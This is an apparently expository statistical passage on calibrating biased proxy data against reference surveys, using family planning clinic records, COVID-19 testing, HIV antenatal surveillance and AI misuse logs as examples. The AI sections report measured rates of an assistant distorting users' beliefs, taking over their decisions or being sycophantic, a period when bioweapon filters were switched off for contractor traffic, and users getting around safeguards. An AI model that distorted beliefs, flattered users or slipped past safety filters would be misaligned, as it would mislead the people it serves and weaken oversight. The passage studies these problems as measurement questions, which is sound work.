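Country A's records had not followed the surveys especially well before then. In 2017 and 2018, survey-based growth in mCPR was at the upper end of the 95% intervals around growth in EMU, so EMU grew more slowly than the surveys indicated. After 2018, EMU grew faster than forecast. Contraceptive use may really have accelerated, as Mooney suggests, but better reporting by clinics could produce the same pattern.

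Country D's records cover only married women and show a decline since the last survey. These records lowered the 2023 estimate by 0.8 points. Country D has no EMU from before that survey, so the model has to estimate its σ from the other countries and whatever it can infer from the later changes. If Country D's records are much worse than average, the decline may not be real.

Country B has one earlier observation, and the survey-based change lies outside its 95% interval. Its visit records still raised the estimate for all women by 1.5 points. This increase relies heavily on how visit records have performed elsewhere, though one mismatch does not prove that a country's records are bad. Country C also has one earlier observation, which matched. Its client records raised the estimate by 1 point, and would have raised it more if s had not grown over time.

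Countries E and F both had surveys in 2022. Current-user records in Country E and visit records in Country F hardly changed the estimates for 2023. This is expected because a recent survey fixes the level and leaves only one year of growth for the records to inform.

Visit records mostly raised the estimates. For married women, their median effect was an increase of 1.3 points, and the largest increase was 1.6. Contraceptive use may have grown faster than expected in most of these countries, but a general improvement in the recording of visits would also raise the estimates.

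### Why the intervals hardly narrowed

Mooney found that adding a source of data had no substantial effect on the width of the credible intervals, although more data usually reduces uncertainty. The 2021 model had produced small reductions. For estimates of mCPR in 2020, Cahill and colleagues found that the 95% intervals narrowed on average by 1 percentage point with visit records, about half a point with client records or shipments, and 0.1 points with current-user records. The largest reduction was 2.7 points, but in Cameroon the interval widened by 0.7 points.

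This is mostly because yearly changes contain no information about the level. Suppose the level at the last survey has a standard deviation of 2 points, and growth in each of the next four years adds an independent error of 1 point. After four years, the standard deviation is √(4 + 4) = 2.8 points, and the 95% interval is 11.1 points wide. Typical client records reduce each year's error to 0.89 points, as in the earlier example. The standard deviation is then 2.7 points and the interval is 10.5 points wide, only about 0.6 points narrower than without the records.

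An interval can widen partly because FPET works on a transformed scale, where a given amount of uncertainty covers more percentage points when mCPR is closer to 50%. If the records raise a low estimate, its interval can therefore widen even though the model has more data. This may have happened in Cameroon, where EMU raised the estimate by 1.2 points.

The records can therefore move a ministry's estimate by several points without making it much more certain. In Country A, the width of the interval alone gives little sign of how much the estimate depends on clinic data.

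### Uncertainty that the model leaves out

The training step treats the survey-based changes in mCPR as exact. They come from a model that fits a smooth curve to surveys several years apart, so they can miss short accelerations and stalls. When EMU correctly records one of these, the training step counts the difference as an error in EMU.

This makes σ too large. If the survey-based changes have an error of 1 point, and EMU has an independent error of 1.4 points in addition to s, the estimate of σ will be √(1² + 1.4²), or about 1.7 points. FPET would then give the records too little weight. σ can instead be too small if the two errors are related. The private-sector correction and the survey-based curve both use the DHS, so an error in one DHS could affect both and make them agree too closely.

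The training data also provide little evidence that EMU responds to changes in mCPR at all. In Mooney's plot, the survey-based changes all lie between about −0.5 and 1.5 points a year, while the axes for EMU extend to tens of points for some record types. Suppose the changes in mCPR had a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the errors in EMU had one of 3 points. With 73 independent observations, the slope of a line relating EMU to the changes in mCPR would have a standard error of about 0.9. The model assumes a slope of 1, which data like these could hardly distinguish from a slope of 0. The tests on held-out surveys, though small, are therefore more convincing evidence than the match in the training data.

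Those tests may be slightly too favourable. If the analysts estimated θ and τ once, using all the surveys, the surveys they later held out had already influenced the error variances. The effect should be small, because these parameters pool data from many countries. For countries with several record types, reviewers also choose the one they consider most suitable. If they choose a series because it has matched past surveys, some of that match will be luck, and the series will tend to match future surveys less closely.

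When a country runs FPET, the software uses the best estimates of θ and τ and ignores their uncertainty. For client records, the standard deviation of θ is 0.27, so the typical σ could easily be 30% higher or lower. For shipments to facilities, the standard deviation is 0.41, so the typical σ could easily be about 50% higher or lower. The effect on a country without its own history is smaller than you might expect from these figures, because the model already allows for large differences between countries. Including the uncertainty in θ for shipments would raise the standard deviation of log σ from 0.84 to about 0.93, and including the uncertainty in τ would raise it further.

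A more serious limitation is that σ stays constant over time, although the quality of a country's records can change. Health ministries know what proportion of clinics sent in their reports each year, but the EMU calculation uses this only to exclude years in which fewer than 60% reported. A year with 61% reporting therefore gets the same σ as a year with 95%. Mooney proposes adding the reporting rate to the model as a measure of quality, so that less complete years would count for less.

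## Estimating bias in the level as well as the changes

FPET uses clinic records only for their yearly changes, so the level of contraceptive use always comes from surveys. That works for a country with a recent survey, but in a town where the survey reached a few dozen people, there is no reliable level to add the changes to.

The alternative is to give the proxy's bias its own parameter and estimate it from the reference measurement, instead of cancelling it out by taking differences.

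### How much likelier infected people were to take a test

England had two sources of swab results during the COVID-19 pandemic. Routine tests went largely to people with symptoms, contacts of known cases and health workers. The REACT study tested random samples from the National Health Service's patient register. It ran roughly monthly, with 95,000 to 175,000 participants a round, but the sample from any single local authority was still small. With 500 swabs and a prevalence of 1.6%, about eight swabs would be positive, and the 95% interval for prevalence would run from roughly 0.7% to 3.1%.

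Routine tests were far more numerous. As a share of tests, positive results overstated prevalence, because infected people were likelier to take a test. As a share of the population they understated it, because many infected people never took one. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, describe this bias with one parameter:

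δ = log(odds of taking a test if infected / odds of taking a test if not infected)

If δ is 0, infection makes no difference to testing. If δ is 3, the odds are about 20 times higher for infected people. For a population of M people, of whom I are infected, the data model is:

positive tests ~ Binomial(I, probability that an infected person takes a test)

negative tests ~ Binomial(M − I, probability that an uninfected person takes a test)

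This version assumes that the tests make no mistakes, though the paper also gives one that allows for them.

Data from London for the week of 14 January 2021 show how the survey determines δ. REACT found 101 infections among 3,778 people, a prevalence of 2.7%, or about 240,000 infected people in a city of about 9 million. Routine testing found 60,749 of them, about 25%, and also tested 266,237 uninfected people, about 3% of the rest of the city. The odds of being tested were therefore 0.33 for infected people and 0.031 for uninfected people. The ratio of these odds is about 11, and its log, δ, is about 2.4. *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (Nicholson, Blangiardo and colleagues, 2021) also estimates δ at 2.4, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 2.7.

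The team estimated δ in this way for each of England's nine regions in every week with REACT data. For the weeks between rounds, they assumed that δ changes gradually:

δ(t) = c + ψ × δ(t−1) + a random shock

Here ψ is between 0 and 1, so δ tends to return to a typical value. The analyst chooses ψ and the size of the shocks, and the width of the interval for δ depends heavily on these choices during a long gap between rounds.

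The estimate for each local authority then uses its region's δ as a prior. Suppose a London borough of 300,000 people has 1,500 positive and 8,500 negative tests. About 2.8% of uninfected residents took a test. With a δ of 2.4, about 24% of infected residents did, so 1,500 positives imply about 6,200 infections, a prevalence of 2.1%. At the ends of the interval for δ, the estimate would be 2.4% or 1.7%. Random variation in the number of positives would change either figure by only a few per cent of its value, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from δ, and every borough in the region shares that error.

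### Keeping the routine tests from setting the level

London had 87 times as many routine tests as REACT tests that week. When Nicholson and colleagues let both sets of tests inform the estimate of prevalence, as an ordinary Bayesian analysis would, the estimate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Its interval, 1.1% to 1.6%, excluded the REACT figure, and the estimate of δ rose to 3.5.

This should not happen, because when δ is unknown, some value of it can explain the routine tests at almost any prevalence, so the tests should contain little information about the level. The error comes largely from a computational shortcut. The model estimates how often uninfected people took tests by dividing negative tests by the whole population instead of the uninfected population. The two rates are equal only if nobody is infected, and with 266,000 negative tests, even the small difference between them counts as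 strong evidence of low prevalence in the model. The paper attributes part of the error to this shortcut, but a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the shortcut could explain the whole drop to 1.4%.

The team "cut" the flow of information so that REACT alone determined regional prevalence, and used the routine tests only to estimate δ given that prevalence. Compared with REACT's own results for London's local authorities, the ordinary analysis was too low by 1.28 percentage points on average (standard error 0.11), and the cut version was too low by 0.01 points (same standard error). Cutting loses information if the model is right, but without it, a small mistake in the data model for the larger source would have halved the estimate here.

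### How close the local estimates came

Nicholson and colleagues compared their local estimates with REACT's local results in five rounds. The average errors were −0.08, −0.07, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.00 percentage points. These errors are small, but prevalence was also low in some rounds. In round 8, the error of −0.07 points was about 4% of the national rate, which *REACT-1 study of coronavirus transmission* (2021) gives as 1.57%. By round 10, prevalence was 0.20%, according to the March edition of *REACT-1 study of coronavirus transmission* (2021), and the error of 0.03 points was about 15% of it.

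The comparison is also an easier test than it looks, because the regional data that set δ came from the middle week of the same round, so the regional average had to be roughly right. Positive and negative errors in different local authorities can also cancel in the average. A harder test left out round 8 and estimated δ for January from the rounds before and after it. The intervals widened, and the average error was 0.05 points (standard error 0.03). This is good evidence that the method can fill a gap between two surveys, but weaker evidence that it can extend the estimates beyond the last survey, when there is no later one to constrain δ.

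Low prevalence makes δ itself harder to estimate. Round 10 found 227 infections in 140,844 swabs, or about 25 per region. Even with data from the whole round, an estimate of a region's prevalence would have a relative standard error of about 20%, and an estimate from a single week would be much less certain.

### When testing changed suddenly

The assumption of gradual change failed in Liverpool. A mass testing pilot began there on 6 November 2020, and the share of tests that were positive fell from 11.9% to 3.6% in a week, largely because many more people without symptoms were taking tests. The model could not change δ that much that quickly in a single city, so it attributed the drop to falling infections and underestimated how many people each infected person was infecting. A week later, its estimate agreed with those of other models again.

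A surge in testing does not always cause this error. In Havering, in east London, testing rose sharply in December 2020 while the share of tests that were positive stayed about the same. A model that used only the number of positive tests wrongly inferred faster transmission. The debiasing model also uses the number of negative tests, and the surge had no obvious effect on its estimates.

Slower changes in the bias were large too. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* (Eales, Haw and colleagues, 2023) used REACT to estimate what share of infections England's testing programme detected. The share was 28% from May to December 2020, 58% from then until July 2021, and 34% from September 2021 to March 2022. Recorded cases would have doubled between the first two periods even if the number of infections had stayed constant. Some of the apparent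 change in the share may come from the method, which assumes that test sensitivity and the time people remain positive were constant. But those would have had to change a great deal to explain a doubling.

### HIV prevalence at antenatal clinics

Many African countries have tested pregnant women for HIV at selected clinics since the early 1990s. Household surveys came later and are less frequent. Clinic figures were almost always higher than survey figures in the 26 countries examined in *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic surveillance*.

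The Estimation and Projection Package (EPP), which countries use to estimate HIV trends, fits an epidemic curve to both sources. Eaton and Bao (2017), in *Accounting for nonsampling error in estimates of HIV epidemic trends*, write its model of the clinic data as:

g(observed prevalence at clinic s in year t) = g(ρ(t)) + α + b(s) + ε(s,t)

Here g is the probit transformation, which maps a percentage to an unbounded scale, and ρ(t) is prevalence in the general population. The bias α is common to all clinics and constant over time. Each clinic also has its own effect b(s), drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the estimate for a clinic with few readings shrinks towards the average. The household surveys measure ρ(t) directly, so the model can separate α from the true level.

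Suppose the true prevalence is 15% and α is 0.1. An average clinic would then report about 17.5%, and a clinic with an effect of 0.2 would report about 23%.

The last term, ε, is the error in a single year's reading. EPP originally counted only the variance from testing a limited number of women. But readings from the same clinic varied more than that, perhaps because laboratories changed their tests or clinics changed which women they included. Eaton and Bao therefore added a second variance and estimated it from the data, separately for each of 40 regions in nine countries.

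The addition typically made the error variance 2.7 times as large. To test it, they repeatedly withheld a tenth of the clinic readings and predicted them from the rest. The 95% intervals contained only 69% of the withheld readings with sampling error alone, and about 90% with the extra variance.

The extra variance matters most when samples are large. If 20% of 300 women at a clinic test positive, the sampling standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and a typical extra variance raises the total to about 4.3. With 30,000 women, the sampling error would shrink to 0.2 points, but the total would still be about 3.7. Without the extra variance, EPP would treat the larger sample's result as nearly exact. Large samples have since become common. Countries have been able to enter results from routine testing of all pregnant women since 2017, as *Sustainable Monitoring and Surveillance Systems to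 Improve HIV Programs* explains.

Overconfidence in the clinic data also distorted the estimates themselves. In Manicaland, Zimbabwe, the original model estimated a sharp peak in prevalence and a rapid fall. With the extra variance, the peak was lower and the fall slower, which matched the household surveys better. The interval was also much wider. Across the 40 regions, relative uncertainty about prevalence typically rose by 40 to 50% for 1990, before the surveys began, but by only 3 to 4% for 2005, because by then the surveys largely determined the level.

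The model still treats the extra errors as independent between clinics, which is doubtful. Country explained 56% of the variation between regions in the size of the extra variance, and Eaton and Bao suspect changes in national procedures. If a country switches to a less specific test, the errors at all its clinics shift together. Averaging over a hundred clinics would then do little to reduce the error, and the model would underestimate how much error remains.

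### A clinic bias that depends on the epidemic

A larger variance does not help if α changes. Johnson, Kubjane and Eaton (2020), in *Challenges in estimating HIV prevalence trends and geographical variation in HIV prevalence*, simulated relationships, contraception, pregnancy and HIV infection in a South African population. They knew the HIV status of everyone in the simulation, so they could calculate the clinic bias directly.

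Adjusting for age, sexual experience and the effect of HIV on fertility did not make the bias constant. From about 2000 it rose among women under 25 and fell steeply among women in their thirties. Much of this change came from how recently women had caught the virus. Pregnancy and new infections both follow recent unprotected sex, so newly infected women are especially likely to appear at antenatal clinics. The bias is therefore larger when the epidemic is growing fast, which makes clinic figures exaggerate that growth.

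Johnson and colleagues then fitted a second model to real clinic and survey data under different assumptions. When they held the simplest version of the bias constant, without adjusting for age, estimates of early prevalence were higher and estimates of new infections were less certain. They consider those prevalence estimates too high. Adjusting for recent infection as well as age roughly halved the variation in the bias in the simulation. It raised estimates of new infections in 2017 by 8% on average, and by 19% in one province.

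The clinic data were still useful. When the team fitted the model to household surveys alone, its estimates of new infections in 2017 stayed similar for most provinces but became less certain for all of them.

### What each design assumes about the bias

FPET treats the errors in successive yearly changes as independent. A level model would give the same result if the bias took an independent random step each year and the analyst knew nothing about where it started. EPP assumes that the average clinic bias is constant, and the COVID-19 model assumes that the bias drifts but tends to return to a typical value. Both assumptions are stronger than FPET's, and they allow older surveys to improve an estimate of today's level.

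Suppose surveys happen every four years with a standard error of 2 points, and each yearly proxy reading has an independent random error of 1 point. Comparing one survey with the same year's proxy reading estimates the bias with a standard deviation of √(4 + 1), or 2.2 points. If the bias is constant, averaging over four surveys reduces this to 1.1 points. Correcting a new proxy reading with that average estimates the true rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Adding the change in the proxy since the latest survey to that survey's result instead gives a standard deviation of √(4 + 2), or 2.4 points.

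Now suppose the bias rises by half a point a year. It is 0, 2, 4 and 6 points in the four survey years, so the average correction is 3 points. Four years after the last survey, the bias is 8 points and the level model's estimate is 5 points too high. The estimate based on changes is only 2 points too high, which is the drift since the last survey. The drift would be hard to spot in advance, because a line fitted to the four comparisons would have a slope only about two standard errors from zero.

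A changes-only model needs the proxy's bias to be stable only after the last reference measurement, but the analyst cannot detect drift in that period from the proxy alone. When the next survey disagrees with the forecast, the analyst still has to decide whether the proxy drifted, the true rate changed unexpectedly, or the survey was wrong.

A level model can correct for drift only if it has enough reference measurements to follow the drift and a realistic rule for how the bias moves between them. It can also hide errors in the reference measurement, because it defines the bias as the difference between the two sources. More than three-quarters of the people REACT invited did not take part, and Nicholson and colleagues assume this did not affect the results. If prevalence were 2% among the 20% who took part and 3% among the other 80%, the true figure would be 2.8%, and the local estimates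 would be nearly 30% too low on average. The validation would still show almost no error, because it compares those estimates with REACT. A changes-only model anchored to the same survey would have the same error in its level, but it would not carry it into areas the survey had barely covered.

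## What AI usage logs and audits each measure

Much of what an AI company records is a judgement, usually made by software, about what a conversation meant, whereas clinic registers record events. Errors therefore enter the company's data before anyone starts counting.

Four kinds of records contain information about misuse. Classifiers flag conversations, and some also block the model's answer. Language models summarize samples of conversations, and other software sorts the summaries into groups. Enforcement teams count the accounts they ban and the appeals they receive. Users submit complaints and ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

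Users can rate harmful conversations highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a count of complaints would miss much of this harm. It would probably miss most misuse too, since someone who got help with a fraud has little reason to report it.

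### Harmful requests, harmful answers and users in distress

A misuse rate covers misuse by users, not bad behavior by the model. Someone who asks for instructions to make a nerve agent has attempted misuse, even if the model behaves well and refuses. The rate's written definition has to state whether refused requests like this one count. If a frightened user describes being followed and the model confirms that there is a conspiracy, the model has behaved badly, but the case falls outside the misuse rate because nobody has misused anything.

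Sharma and colleagues measured something closer to the conspiracy case, which they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could lead a user to form false beliefs, or to leave moral judgements and personal decisions largely to the AI. Their screening step discards conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, on the grounds that a model should not empower such people, so their rates exclude most misuse by design.

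OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports separately how often users show signs of distress and how well the model responds to them. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of inadequate responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The share of users who show signs of distress could have stayed the same while the responses improved.

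These are useful here even though none is a misuse rate. The companies produced them by running classifiers over real traffic, and a misuse rate from the same tools would have the same problems.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

OpenAI estimates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rates differ because a user counts once no matter how many of their messages show signs, while every ordinary message they send lowers the message rate. If 10,000 people each sent 35 messages in a week, these rates would mean that 7 people and 35 of the 350,000 messages showed possible signs, an average of five messages for each of those people.

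| What the rate covers | Unit | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% | OpenAI |
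| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe user vulnerability | Conversations | About 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |

The ratio of the two suicide figures is meaningless because they use different units and only the message rate includes implicit signs. Adding the three user rates would also be a mistake because, as OpenAI notes, some people fall into more than one category.

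For misuse, the choice of unit can matter even more. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 100 messages across 10 conversations, and one account sends two harmful messages in each of five conversations. The misuse rate is 0.1% of accounts, 0.05% of conversations or 0.01% of messages. If the same account also runs a script that sends 10,000 harmful messages, the message rate rises to about 9% while the account rate stays at 0.1%.

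The rate among accounts also depends on the length of the period. With a stable user base and a weekly rate of 0.07%, the rate over ten weeks could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to 0.7%, if different people do each week.

Classifier errors also grow when an analyst moves from a small unit, such as a message, to a larger one, such as a conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a conversation counts as flagged if any of its messages is. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of being flagged. A shift towards longer conversations would then raise the flagged share even if misuse stayed the same. Auditors therefore have to label the same unit that the classifier's flags are counted in, or estimate the conversion between units, as family planning analysts do when they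 estimate the number of users from injection visits.

### Bans and published cases

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). This roughly eightfold rise could come from more misuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts. Anthropic also bans people for reasons largely unrelated to harm, such as using the service from a country where it is unavailable.

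The ban count does not give a misuse rate because it comes without the total number of accounts. Even with that total, an analyst would need to know what share of misusers Anthropic catches. Ten thousand correct bans could be half of 20,000 misusers or a tenth of 100,000. Ban counts could still track changes in misuse if enforcement stayed the same, but an eightfold jump in bans makes constant enforcement hard to believe.

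It is hard to tell from the ban count how many bans were wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The total number of wrongful bans would be about 42,000 if everyone who did not appeal deserved their ban, or about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

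Counts can reflect the detection tools more than the behaviour. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for child abuse material in those six months, 84% came from hash matching, which compares uploads with images already on file. A classifier for new material accounted for 2,018. Hash matching is a much easier task, so the lower count for new material does not mean that such material is rare.

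Published case studies are even less suited to estimating a misuse rate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company picked because they were notable. The cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen and how they work. A report could contain twice as many cases simply because the company had hired more investigators.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

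The disempowerment study can estimate rates because Sharma and colleagues started with a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and passed on 110,233 (7.4%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on seven scales from "none" to "severe". Three scales cover kinds of disempowerment potential, and the other four cover conditions that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability.

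Potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three at the severe level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. With so many conversations, the 95% interval for sampling error is only about 0.072% to 0.080%. But as with the million biased records, the most important errors don't come from sampling, so this interval doesn't include them.

One of those errors comes from the screening. To measure it, the team ran both the screener and the full classifier on 5,000 conversations that users had submitted with feedback. The screener dropped 11.7% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. If it misses severe distortion cases at that rate in ordinary traffic, the estimate should be about 0.086%, so this error alone would put it outside the sampling interval.

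It is doubtful whether the 11.7% applies to ordinary traffic, though. The screener kept 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7.4% of the main sample, so the two groups clearly differ. The test also treats Opus's ratings as the truth, so it cannot detect cases that both models miss.

The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. If software development grew faster than everything else, the overall rate would fall even if the rate within each subject stayed the same. Subjects are therefore natural segments for a hierarchical model, as countries are in FPET.

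The study also counted conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened, for example because a user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Opus flagged 0.048% of conversations for signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and 0.018% for signs that they had taken actions they would not otherwise have endorsed. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because people who regret something may never return to tell the assistant. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false positives would inflate the rates, and the team had only a handful of real examples to use in refining the prompts.

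### What 50 conversations can establish

To check the seven scales, one person rated 50 conversations on all of them. Opus gave the same rating in 260 of the 350 cases (74%) and was within one level in 337 (96%).

The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the scale has only four levels and ratings one level apart count as agreement. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would agree with every human rating except "severe". The measure also counts it as agreement when the person chose "moderate" and the model chose "severe", an error that would inflate the estimated rate of severe cases. If 1% of conversations are moderate and 0.05% are severe, a model that rated one in twenty of the moderate ones as severe would add another 0.05% and double the estimate.

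The 350 ratings are not independent, because each conversation has seven of them. If they were independent, the 95% interval for exact agreement would be about 70% to 79%. If the seven ratings of a conversation tended to be right or wrong together, the interval could be as wide as 62% to 86%.

For a rate near 1 in 1,000, what matters most is the model's false positive rate, or how often it rates a conversation as severe when it is not. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3/n. So even if all 50 conversations had been free of severe distortion and the model had rated none of them severe, its false positive rate could have been as high as 6%. The actual test was weaker because the team deliberately included extra severe cases, which left fewer conversations that could reveal false positives.

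Opus rated only the 110,233 conversations that passed screening, and it rated 1,140 of them, about 1%, as severe. A false positive rate of 1% among screened conversations could therefore produce the whole result with no real cases. To rule that out, the team would need about 300 screened conversations that were not severe, with no false positives among them. To show that false positives make up at most a tenth of the severe ratings, it would need about 3,000 such conversations. Without the screener, the same two tests would take roughly 4,000 and 40,000 conversations.

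The sample was also limited to English conversations that came from user feedback. Only one person labelled them, so it is unknown how far another would have agreed. The exercise supports the claim that Opus's ratings roughly follow a person's sense of severity, but it cannot show whether the true rate of severe distortion is close to 0.076%, half that or double.

### Summaries without the conversations

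Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool Anthropic has since renamed Insights. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with it (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with an AI, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using one, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

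Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a tool in which researchers write a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. The software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, which Claude names and describes. The researchers get only the tallies and descriptions, never the text of a conversation.

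This protects users' privacy, but it prevents researchers from checking an answer against the conversation it came from. The partners therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. In Oxford's study, Anthropic removed all the results of one question because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The disempowerment ratings were also validated on conversations unlike ordinary traffic, so they could be less accurate on that traffic than the validation suggests.

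Anthropic warns that the clusters cannot support strong claims about how common different harms are. One of its two main reasons is that a question can force Claude to choose a category when none fits. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a problem in every one. If one conversation in 1,000 had a real problem, a sample of 250,000 would contain 250 real cases, but the clusters would also describe problems in the other 249,750. Adding a "nothing notable" option helps, as does running a separate classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags.

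The other bias is overstated severity. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to mention problems it could reasonably let pass. Ordinary agreement with a user can end up labelled "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's name also tends to reflect its worst conversations, so a reader who assumes every conversation in the cluster is that bad will overestimate the harm.

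An earlier check of the tool found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That check covered only questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic cautions against citing it for judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Cluster sizes are also unstable, because two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for estimating how common something is, but their error rates still have to be estimated.

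These biases mostly exaggerate harm, but the tool can also understate it. It drops or merges clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only two or three times in a sample of this size. Anthropic also altered or removed some clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. In each study, its redactions affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in the open-ended clusters. The samples left out business customers and developers who reach Claude through its programming interface, so the results do not cover misuse by those groups.

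### Traffic that the classifiers never saw

A count of flags also depends on whether the classifier was running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which contractors test and rate its models. The gap involved around 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the same figures.

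The cause was a setting meant for internal use. According to The Next Web, it switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so finding suspicious exchanges later required going back to the transcripts. In the logs, the eleven months without coverage would have looked like months without misuse. An AI company therefore needs to know what share of traffic each classifier checked, which is the equivalent of the clinics' reporting rate.

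After finding the gap, Anthropic ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

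About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. A classifier can correctly identify the content of such a transcript and still wrongly count it as misuse, so the written definition of misuse needs a rule for authorised testing. Dividing the 1,197 transcripts by the 133 million exchanges also doesn't give a rate, because the units differ.

The review is decent evidence that there was no blatant misuse on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about subtle misuse, because Sonnet 5 may have missed some, and reading only transcripts that it had flagged or that came from known tests cannot show how much. Contractors are also a small and unusual group, so the gap would hardly affect an estimate for ordinary consumers. Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it does not know about.

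### What would count as a reference audit

An audit has to meet several conditions before an analyst can use it to calibrate flags, and none of the studies described here meets all of them.

Auditors need to know each conversation's probability of selection so that they can read more of the suspicious ones and correct for this with weights. If they read one in 10 flagged conversations and one in 10,000 unflagged ones, each harmful conversation they find counts as 10 if it was flagged or 10,000 if it was not. The 50 conversations in the disempowerment study overrepresented severe cases, and Sharma and colleagues give no selection probabilities, so nobody can convert the results into error rates for ordinary traffic.

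A written definition of misuse has to state the unit counted, the period covered, and how to treat difficult cases such as refused requests, authorised tests and fiction. It also has to stay the same between audits. OpenAI warns that its categories and tools will change, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. When a company changes its definition, auditors can relabel part of an old sample under the new one to show how much of any difference in the figures comes from the wording.

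Agreement between labellers needs measuring, because experts disagree more than you might expect. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations were desirable. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two clinicians each call half of the responses undesirable, they will agree half the time by chance. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68%, and an observed 74% would be little better than chance.

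When misuse is rare, overall agreement between labellers is almost useless. Suppose two people label 10,000 conversations and each marks 10 as harmful, with no overlap. They agree on 99.8% of the conversations but on none that either marked as harmful, so auditors should report how often a second labeller confirms a harmful label. Auditors also need a very low false positive rate. If the true misuse rate is 0.1% and a labeller wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 500, the audited rate will be about 0.3%, and the analyst will calibrate the classifier to that inflated figure.

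Finally, auditors need access to conversations that no classifier flagged. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, an audit of the 1,395 flagged ones would find the same 400 harmful conversations whether the classifier had missed 100 others or 1,000. Auditors should sample from the service's full record of requests, because the classifier's own logs would leave out any traffic it never checked, such as the contractors' exchanges.

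Audits conflict with privacy mostly because they require access to users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues viewed no user data without permission, which is presumably why they validated their ratings on conversations that users had sent in as feedback. A company could have a model label the unflagged conversations instead, but someone would still have to check the model's labels on similar conversations. It could also ask a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations, but people planning something harmful would be the least likely to agree.

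## Correcting flagged counts for classifier error when misuse is rare

Even an audit that met all these conditions would measure only how often the classifier makes mistakes. An analyst would still have to convert the share of conversations the classifier flags into a misuse rate.

Let π be the misuse rate, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Harmful conversations are a share π of traffic, and the classifier flags a share s of them. Harmless conversations are the remaining 1 − π, and it flags a share f of those. The flagged share p is therefore:

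p = πs + (1 − π)f

Rearranging gives p − f = π(s − f), and so:

π = (p − f)/(s − f)

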